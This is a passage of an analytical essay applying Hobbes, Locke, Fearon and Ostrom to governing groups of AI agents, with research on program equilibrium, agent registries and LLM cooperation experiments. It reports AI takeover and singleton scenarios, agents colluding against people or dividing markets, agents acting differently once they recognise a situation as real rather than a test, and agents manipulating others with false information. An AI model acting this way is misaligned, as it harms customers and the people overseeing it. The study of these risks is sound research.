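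Hobbes did not argue that kings need a ruler above them, though his logic seems to imply it. He observed that independent kings are always poised to fight, like gladiators, with forts and guns on their borders and spies in each other's countries. But because they also protect their subjects' work, he thought their rivalry doesn't produce the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

Many AI agents are in a similar position. Two companies whose agents compete are more like two kingdoms than two people alone in a forest, since both keep paying their staff and serving their customers. Hobbes's argument therefore supports an authority inside each company or country but gives little support to a worldwide one. But his exception would no longer apply if fighting between agents regularly disabled the banks and power networks that everyone uses, because ordinary people would then be as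 insecure as they would be without any government.

John Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), also described independent rulers as living in a state of nature, his term for life without a common judge. He added that treaties don't end the state of nature, and that only an agreement to form a single community does. By this standard, AI agents could have contracts with one another and still be in a state of nature. Locke didn't treat the state of nature as an emergency, and he expected some people would always live in it.

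### Locke's objection

Locke agreed that people need government, because without it they have no settled law, no impartial judge and often no power strong enough to carry out a just sentence. But he objected to an absolute sovereign, and compared people who accept one to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions. He argued that people leave the state of nature because they are bad judges in their own disputes, but an absolute ruler also judges his own disputes, and nobody can appeal against him. His subjects are therefore still in a state of nature with respect to him, except that they have given up their means of defence.

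He also thinks it is worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because the commander is no more likely than anyone else to have good intentions and has 100,000 times the force.

Hobbes's account suggests in reply that the 100,000 would not stay separate, since the attackers who come for the farmer's field arrive as a group. So the disagreement depends partly on whether people without a sovereign would remain individuals or form gangs. AI agents make gangs more likely, because one owner can already command thousands of them, as OpenAI did in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. An owner could therefore become Locke's lion before anyone had set up a government, and Locke's comparison would then be between that private lion and a government.

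Locke's remedy was a limited government. Rulers would govern by published laws and obey those laws themselves, different people would ideally make and enforce the laws, and the community could take its power back from rulers who betrayed its trust. To do that, the community must still have some strength of its own, and agents that had already surrendered their passwords would have none.

### Who pays for the punishing

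Locke thought that in a state of nature everyone has a right to punish offenders. He also saw that offenders fight back, which makes punishing them dangerous and sometimes ruinous for those who attempt it, so punishment happens only if someone accepts that risk.

In the flooding example, one flooder makes each of the other nine agents lose 2 points, or 18 in total. Suppose that any of the nine could stop it by giving up 6 points. Stopping it is worthwhile for the nine together, but the agent that does so gives up 6 points to save itself 2, so each would prefer that another agent did it.

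The group could try punishing members who never help. But punishing also takes effort, and each agent would again prefer to leave it to others, so the group would need to punish those who fail to punish the unhelpful, and so on without end. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, calls this higher-order free-riding, which means following the rules without helping to enforce them. He writes that it undermines cooperation in large groups and that a central power to punish can prevent it.

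A central enforcer does this by replacing the duty to punish with a tax. If all ten agents pay 0.6 points, the enforcer collects the 6 it needs, and each law-abiding agent pays 0.6 to avoid losing 2. Refusing to pay becomes an offence, just as flooding is. The enforcer is strong enough to punish refusal and has a reason to, because the tax is its income. The agents no longer have to decide whether to take risks for one another.

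This solution still leaves nobody to punish the enforcer if it takes the money and does nothing, or if it raises the tax to 1.9. Some groups also don't need an enforcer. If stopping a flooder cost only 1, any of the nine would gain by doing it alone. Software may make some punishments that easy, such as ignoring all messages from a known offender. A central enforcer is most useful when punishment takes a lot of resources, and confronting a very powerful agent would take an enormous amount.

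### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to favour selfish AI systems, proposes a coalition that could restrain agents from outside. He argues that giving every agent a good goal would not be enough, because separate goals can clash. In 2010, for example, one part of the US government was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Agents can also produce a result together that none of them wants. He takes his model for the coalition from anthropology.

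Many hunter-gatherer groups have no chief who can give orders. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) argues that these groups stay that way deliberately. They disapprove of bossiness, and the followers dominate anyone who tries to lead too forcefully, an arrangement Boehm calls a "reverse dominance hierarchy". An *American Scientist* review of his later book stresses that the weaker members have to be aggressive and vigilant as a group to keep would-be rulers in check.

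Hendrycks contrasts it with life among capuchin monkeys, where the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Humans can resist such a male because they can organise and because weapons allow a weak person to defeat a strong one. This is very close to Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest. Hobbes's people respond to this vulnerability by creating a ruler, whereas the people Boehm describes use it to stop anyone from becoming one.

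Other anthropologists think coalitions explain only part of this equality. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, list several other causes, mostly rooted in self-interest, including demands for a share of food, the pooling of risk, and the freedom to move to another camp. Banding together may therefore work less well for AI agents that cannot get away from a bully. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* reports that the two researchers also found some inequality in even the most egalitarian groups.

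In Hendrycks's version, many AI agents with different goals would delegate power to a common body in exchange for protection and order. People would belong to it too, and would help create it by building the technical means for agents to cooperate openly. If one agent tried to seize control, the others would join together to stop it. He wants this work to begin early, because the designers of the internet gave little thought to security and decades of repairs have not made up for it. Regulation might stop a malicious AI system from appearing, but he thinks a coalition would be the best protection against one that already exists.

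He acknowledges that the plan has weaknesses. A coalition of this kind is useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power is often very concentrated. He notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity. A sufficiently robust AI system might also have no weakness that cheap weapons could exploit.

Hendrycks also worries about collusion. The channels that let agents cooperate against a dangerous agent would also let them cooperate against people, which he says would be catastrophic. Even without collusion, the coalition would replace the risk of a single bad agent with the risk that a whole system fails. Hendrycks says only that it is "plausible" that a group of agents with differing goals would be less risky than a single powerful AI system.

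Hendrycks wants the coalition to depend on humans to prevent collusion. But humans may eventually have little to offer in return. Some very unequal partnerships survive in nature, such as the one between corals and algae. People could try to create a similar dependence, for example by designing AI systems that cannot function properly or spread unless humans are doing well. He expects that selection might eventually produce systems that get around any such design, so the dependence may only be temporary.

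### Forty agents against one

Suppose 41 agents hold all the resources in an economy. One wants to rule, and the other 40, who have equal resources, form a coalition against it. For simplicity, assume that the side with more resources wins.

| | Would-be ruler holds 30% | Would-be ruler holds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Held by each of the other 40 | 1.75% | 1% |
| Held by all 40 together | 70% | 40% |
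| Members needed to beat the ruler | 18 | 60 would only tie |
| Members who must change sides for the ruler to win | 12 | none |

With 30% of the total strength, the would-be ruler is 17 times as strong as any other agent but still loses badly to all of them together. The coalition could win even if 22 members stayed out. It is more vulnerable to bribery, since the ruler wins if 12 members change sides. Free-riding is also a risk, because one member's absence lowers the coalition's strength only from 70 to 68.25. Each member may therefore assume that its absence won't matter, but the coalition loses if 23 of them stay out.

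If the ruler holds 60% of the resources, the coalition loses even if every member fights, unless each unit of its resources is worth more than 1.5 of the ruler's. Good defences might provide that advantage, but they would only help the members keep what they have. To restrain the ruler, they would have to attack, and the ruler might then have the advantage.

The change from the first case to the second could happen peacefully. If the would-be ruler's resources grew 10% a period and everyone else's grew 8%, its share would rise from 30% to more than half after 47 periods. The coalition would have to act before then, perhaps against an agent that had harmed nobody. In Hobbes's state of war, distrust likewise drives people to attack others before they become too strong.

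People could change the result in either case. If they still controlled the electricity supply to the would-be ruler's data centres, they could stop it at 60% or even at 90%. As long as they keep that control, their help is worth more to the coalition than another twenty members, which gives them a better bargaining position than Hendrycks expects humans to have later.

### A government or a balance of power

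If the 40 agents keep their own resources and combine only when someone threatens to dominate them, they maintain a balance of power. Nobody governs them in ordinary times, and nothing stops them from flooding each other's channels. Hobbes would expect such an alliance to collapse into new quarrels after its first victory.

Hendrycks describes a stronger arrangement, in which AI agents delegate their power to a coalition that he likens to Hobbes's collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. The coalition would be a government of AI agents. It would become a *world* government only if it also claimed the right to decide when human states could use force, which he doesn't propose. If it were unbreakable, it would also be a singleton.

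The hunter-gatherers fall between a government and a balance of power. They have no ruler or officials, but the group enforces at least one rule on everyone, with force no single member can resist. An AI Leviathan would probably start in this middle position. That position would be hard to keep, because free-riding gives members a reason to set up regular taxes and a permanent enforcer. Boehm, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, saw a "potentially explosive political tension" in every reverse dominance hierarchy and thought it important for explaining how states arose.

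The outcome could depend on what the coalition does with the resources it wins. If the 40 agents defeat the one that held 30% and divide its resources equally, each ends up with 2.5% and none can threaten the rest. If they put the 30% into a common fund for future defence, whoever controls the fund is as strong as the defeated agent was.

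## Whether AI agents could keep agreements without a ruler

If the 40 agents never set up a common fund, nobody can seize it, but they would then have to rely on agreements. States have no common ruler and spend most of their time at peace, so some agreements evidently hold without the enforcing power that Hobbes thought they needed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fail to reach an agreement, given that war harms both sides.

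### Why rational parties fight

Suppose two states dispute $100. A war would cost each $20, and each has an even chance of winning all of it. War is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first side would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Such deals exist as long as fighting costs something and neither side enjoys gambling.

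An explanation of war must therefore identify what prevents a deal, not just point out that nothing prevents war. Fearon considers three possible obstacles: the parties have secrets, they cannot commit to an agreement, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. The same obstacles could stop AI agents from agreeing, whether they fight by attacking each other's computers or by flooding a shared channel.

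### Secrets

If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational parties with the same information would not disagree about who would win, so at least one must know something that the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or conceal its plans.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had boasted of this, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

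AI agents might be able to share such information more safely. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove a fact without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that its account holds at least a million dollars without disclosing the balance. Two rivals could also run an encrypted calculation on their secret plans to learn who would probably win. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes something similar for safety standards, with companies testing their AI models privately and sharing only the results with evaluators.

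These methods prove facts about data, but somebody still has to check that the data match the world. It is also easier for an agent to prove that it has something than to prove that it has nothing else. An agent could prove that it controls 1,000 computers, but to prove that it controls no others, it would have to account for every computer it might be using. The methods therefore work better against bluffing than against concealment, and concealment is the bigger problem for any agreement that limits its members' power.

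### Promises

Two parties that keep no secrets from each other may still fail to agree because one of them would later break the deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

In the $100 dispute, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, so a stable deal would have to give the two sides at least $110 in total, which is more than there is to divide. If attackers won only 60% of the time, a surprise attack would be worth $40 and an even split would be stable. Defences that make surprise attacks less likely to succeed can therefore make agreements easier to keep.

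Changes in power cause a similar problem. Suppose $100 is at stake in each of three years, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. One side has an even chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance afterwards. If it fights now, it expects to gain $130, which is half of $300 minus the $20 cost of war. If it waits, it will gain nothing by fighting next year, because a 10% chance of winning the remaining $200 is worth only the $20 that war costs. Its rival can then demand all the remaining money, so waiting would bring at most this year's $100. The declining side therefore attacks, although an even split every year would have given each side $150.

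Fearon argues that German leaders were readier to risk war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growing strength and could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint. Foresight Institute sees the same danger in AI, since people who believe that a rival's AI system will soon be able to take over the world have a reason to attack first, even if they are wrong.

A rising agent might be able to make a promise that a rising state cannot. It could rewrite its own code to rule out certain demands, let others inspect the code, and put some of its computers under joint control. European powers did something comparable when they gained territory and let their rivals gain some too, which made an attack less tempting. The agent's promise would be reliable only to the extent that it could not change the code back.

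### Prizes that cannot be split

Two sides may also fight because they can't divide what they both want. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who should become king of Spain, and only one candidate could take the throne. Fearon finds this kind of explanation less convincing than the other two, because the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If the $100 couldn't be divided, a coin toss for it would still be worth $50 on average to each side, compared with $30 for war.

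Two agents can toss a coin fairly without trusting each other. Each secretly picks 0 or 1 and publishes a scrambled version, which fixes the choice without revealing it. Then both reveal their choices. One agent wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. An agent that sees it has lost might refuse to reveal its number, so each should first put down a deposit that it loses if it refuses.

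The loser of a coin toss could also refuse to hand over the prize. This is why Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A smart contract can transfer money to the winner, but it cannot make the loser give up a data centre.

### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player version of the flooding problem. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and if they meet only once, neither can punish the other later.

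In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. The simplest solution is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining copy defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. The program punishes a deviation in the same move, without a third party.

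Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold it down. In this game that minimum is 0. The programs could therefore sustain an outcome in which one player always cooperates and gets 0.5, while the other defects half the time and gets 2.5. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Readable code makes a good agreement possible, but the players still have to settle on one, and a strong bargainer may get most of the benefit.

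The one-line program is also fragile. Two players who wrote the same rule in different words, or with one extra space, would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help, but whoever drew it up would have considerable power.

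### Cooperation by proof

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each runs the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating outright and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it. If that chance is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, emphasise that such programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, even if their code differs.

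Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. But when two FairBots meet, each seems unable to decide until the other has.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" about some statement, it can also prove the statement itself. The relevant statement here is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if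 they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with one another and with FairBot, but they exploit programs that always cooperate.

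The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the idea also works when programs consider only proofs up to a fixed length. They warn that the results can be surprising. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, which sounds more generous than FairBot. When two copies of it meet and can search through long enough proofs, both defect, because Löb's theorem makes mutual defection provable.

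Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, including a version of FairBot. Programs that earned more became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every population they sampled ended in complete cooperation. However, the researchers worked out the results of the proof-based programs mathematically, because running their proof searches would take an impractical amount of computing.

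### When the agent is a neural network

Most AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Proof-based cooperation could work between such agents only if each could see the network the other will use, predict from it what the other will do, and be sure the other won't replace it later. Prediction is the hardest part, because large networks are still too opaque for anyone to prove what they will do.

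Testing the other agent is easier but much weaker, because an agent that has passed a set of tests can still behave differently in any situation it recognises as real. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what they do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

Tennenholtz's fragile program suits neural networks better, because two files can be compared without anyone understanding them. Agents that run on exact copies of one network, with the same instructions and memory, could recognise each other and cooperate. But agents with different owners normally have different instructions, so this would mostly help agents with the same owner cooperate.

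Alternatively, a network could write a short, readable program to act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better. An occasional mistake may be acceptable in small trades, but it could be fatal for the gunslingers. The program also controls only the actions an agent takes through it, so the agent could keep its published trading rules while attacking its partner by another route.

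### The fishers of Alanya

People have kept agreements for centuries without reading each other's minds. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes about 100 fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. The competition raised everyone's costs.

Members of the local cooperative spent about ten years working out a remedy. They listed the usable fishing spots, spaced widely enough that a net at one would not block the fish at the next. Each September the eligible fishers draw lots for their starting spots. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots as the fish migrate.

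A fishing spot is an indivisible prize, so the fishers share it by chance and rotation, as Fearon suggests. The system is also easy to enforce, because nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish a stranger's offence. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and find any intruder there, and the others support the fisher's claim because their own turns depend on the same rule.

Laboratory experiments support this. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Ostrom and her colleagues found that groups sharing a resource reached 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate. Groups that could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties reached 97% to 100%. But unlike the participants, AI agents can multiply. If one fisher in Alanya could enter the lottery under 100 extra names, he would hold 101 of the 200 places.

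From many such cases, Ostrom drew eight design principles common to arrangements that last. Several of them depend on knowing who the members are.

| Ostrom's principle | If members can copy themselves or hide |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Fails unless someone can link agents to owners |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Survives, if shares go to owners and not to each copy |
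| Users can help change the rules | Fails if every copy gets a vote |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Works for recorded actions, but not for hidden agents |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Fails if each new copy counts as a first offender |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Survives, and software may make them cheaper |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Survives, since it depends on governments |
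| Larger systems build on smaller ones | Survives only if the smaller ones know their members |

Ostrom considered even the Alanya system fragile, partly because it lacked firm limits on who could fish. The state also gave it some help. The fishers deposited their list with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

### Companies run by AI agents

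In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a way to identify the members of a society of AI agents. They imagine a home assistant that launches 17 copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies bring in other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI wants to know who entered a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility.

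Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI actor with coherent goals. Only thick identity lets a court punish the AI itself when its human owner had little control.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would have legal force only if they carried its digital certificate. The agents in charge would guard the certificate, because an agent with other goals could use it to spend the company's money and computing power. If they trusted the wrong agents, the company would tend to go bankrupt. An agent could not escape punishment by copying itself, because even a thousand copies that depend on one company would all suffer if it lost its assets.

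The plan depends heavily on the state. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the law would have to make these companies mandatory, and courts would have to seize their assets. An agent on stolen computers could run without a certificate, though it would have trouble owning anything or making enforceable contracts.

### Separated powers and governance graphs

Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity is a design for an economy of agents with many owners. The agents debate and vote on rules, which they write as smart contracts on a public blockchain. Ordinary software then carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes. Anyone can read the contracts, even if the agents' reasoning may be opaque.

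In AgentCity, the agents decide what work gets done, but only humans can change the foundational contracts. Four kinds of official "clerk" agent register members, organise debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. Contracts limit the clerks' powers, but members cannot elect the clerks. Every agent has a traceable human owner, and penalties reach that owner through existing legal and social systems. AgentCity therefore relies on courts and on the people who wrote its foundational rules, who resemble the owners of a platform. AgentCity assumes that most owners are reasonable, but those who avoid registering are less likely to be.

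In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) are more concerned that agents that behave well alone may learn to collude when they interact. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence. Rewards and penalties should then make obeying the rules the best choice even for an agent that doesn't care about them. As in the flooding example, this works only if somebody operates the monitors and can take something the agent values.

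Looser arrangements face this problem too. In what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, organisations accept common rules, but they normally need contracts that a court will enforce or a platform owner who can expel members. In open environments, any governance is polycentric, meaning it comes from several largely independent centres of authority. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation entering such an environment either restrict its agents to a narrow range of actions or take part in the shared governance. They also find that some risks are not the responsibility of any existing actor.

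All these designs rely on existing states or platforms, but none requires a *world* government. Many national courts could enforce agreements if they recognised each other's registers and judgments. The designs are weakest for agents whose owners no court can reach, which is also where Hobbes's argument for a sovereign is strongest.

### Whether full agreement is a ruler under another name

If the remaining gaps closed and all agents permanently bound themselves to one set of rules, they would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which includes even an unbreakable alliance. People who prefer agreements to a single authority would then disagree with him only about what form the singleton should take.

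One reply is that a set of rules need not be a decision-making agency. Foresight Institute compares civilisation to a computer's operating system, which enforces a few simple rules and lets specialised programs cooperate without a central planner. The members of a civilisation never have to agree on a common goal, and they keep each other in check. A ban on attacking other agents' computers, for example, would not settle taxes, territory or most other matters. It would therefore not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires control over the major features of the world. But rules this narrow might also not limit the slow, peaceful competition that worries him.

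The better reply is to accept the label and argue that the form matters. People fear a single authority mainly because whoever controls it could give new orders that nobody can refuse. If no one administers the rules, no one can use them to give new orders, and an ambitious agent would have no position of power to seize. But permanent rules will eventually contain mistakes, and somebody must be able to correct them. In AgentCity, the humans who can rewrite the foundational contracts have that power. If a worldwide version gave it to one small group, that group would be the ruler. Requiring the consent of many independent owners, each with enough computing power to resist the rest, would avoid creating a ruler, but a few owners could then block a correction that everyone else needed.

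## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

The arguments so far depend on assumptions about how AI agents would treat one another. Researchers have begun to test these by putting language-model agents in groups, giving them something to share, and recording what they do. The groups are mostly small and the agents play for points, but the results bear on whether agents could cooperate without a ruler and how they might behave as rulers.

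### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and everyone in the group got an equal share. If all seven agents are in one group, each token in the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns the most by giving nothing.

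Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups. In one, members can do nothing about free-riders. In the other, they can reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient. Each agent gets another 20 tokens for this stage. Counting those, it earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so none can build a reputation.

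| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
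| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end about 93% of them had moved to the group with sanctions. Llama came close to these results. The models in the bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they cooperated less. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

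Joining the group with sanctions was not enough to produce cooperation. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined it but still contributed only about half its tokens. At high effort, it earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishments probably caused the loss, since each one destroys 4 tokens in total. However, the researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of o1-preview, compared with five of each of the others.

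The models also relied more on rewards to enforce the rules than people did. The human players gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88, and Llama gave about one punishment for every 17 rewards. Rewards may be enough when every member of a group is willing to contribute, so the success of the Llama groups is weak evidence that such agents would confront a determined cheat.

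### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Those models are now old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the newer ones nearly always defected in games played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The change may be partly due to the instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, so an agent that defected was doing what it was told. But many owners will want their agents to get the best deal they can, so it is useful to know which rules make selfish agents cooperate.

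The researchers used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game for three players, a trust game in which one player can invest with another, and a pricing game in which each player gains by undercutting the other. They then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get a new partner each round and can see the partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's past partners.
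- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone has seen.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A simple contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used here, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both players agree that anyone who defects must give 2 points to the other, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its victim with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

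In the table below, 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which models that earned more made up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal numbers | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
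| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection made the outcome worse when no mechanism rewarded cooperation and much better when one did. So Hendrycks may be right that competition favours selfish agents but wrong that they will behave badly. These agents were told to be selfish, and they cooperated when the rules made it in their interest to do so. Part of the improvement came from weaker models becoming less common, since they often failed to work out that cooperating would benefit them.

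Reputation did worst, which is a problem for a society of agents that mostly deal with strangers. The agents punished defection, defecting at least 80% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation earned an agent little. Giving the agents more information about past dealings made things worse.

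The experiments with the two most effective mechanisms, contracts and mediators, also left out the hardest part of enforcement. The experimenters' software made every contract payment and carried out every mediator's plan, so no agent could refuse to pay or attack the mediator. On the open internet, somebody would have to enforce the contracts and plans. Repeated interaction needs no enforcer, but it works only for agents that expect to meet again.

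Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents may cooperate with one another in ways that harm other people. Lee and colleagues cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided the market among themselves without being told to. A contract that ended a price war would count as a success in these games, but customers would pay higher prices.

### Five agents and a fishery

Shared fisheries allow a closer comparison with Ostrom's work. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2024 study, agents had to limit their catches so the fish could recover. All but the most powerful models failed, and even the best kept the fishery alive less than 54% of the time.

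In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante used language-model agents to repeat a 1992 experiment by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner. The original tested Hobbes's view that agreements are only words unless somebody can enforce them. Dante reports that the agents reproduced the experiment's central results. According to Ruan and Zhang, the five agents reached 100% of the best possible outcome when they could make agreements and penalise violations, but failed when they could only talk. Talking usually helps human groups even without penalties, so on this point the agents fitted Hobbes's view better than people do.

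Penalties do not have to come from a ruler, though. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a fishery in which agents cooperated until one greedy outsider arrived. The fish were gone within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not help. The researchers then let the agents vote, and whenever a majority agreed, the offender's catch went back into the water. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models.

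This remedy works because it makes cheating pointless and requires almost nothing of the voters, since the software does the punishing. But the others must still be able to take back the catch, so an agent that had already sold its fish would escape punishment.

Voters can also reject rules they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote their own laws for a fishery and could fine members, move resources between them or expel them. In the harshest version, the catch could not feed all five. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, and then voted them down. An authority that could overrule them could have kept the group alive by choosing who would starve, but many people would see that power as a reason not to have such an authority.

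Most of these experiments give every agent the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied unequal power, and in its case studies, some agents manipulated others by misrepresenting information. A penalty system that works among five equally powerful agents may therefore fail when one agent controls what the others know.

### Hundreds of agents

Competing AI systems have already caused some harm outside the laboratory. Programs that collect training data for language models have overloaded small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline, much like the agents that flood a shared channel. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case as a reason to study large groups.

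Because asking a language model for every decision would be expensive with hundreds of agents, the researchers instead asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a collective strategy, and half asked for a selfish one. This produced 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a game in which disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute, and a shared resource that regrows if players leave enough of it. In each round, a program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

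The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of the models and one of the attitudes. Users who heard that another user's assistant was earning more tended to copy that user's choice of assistant. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on how many assistants played together.

| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
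|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

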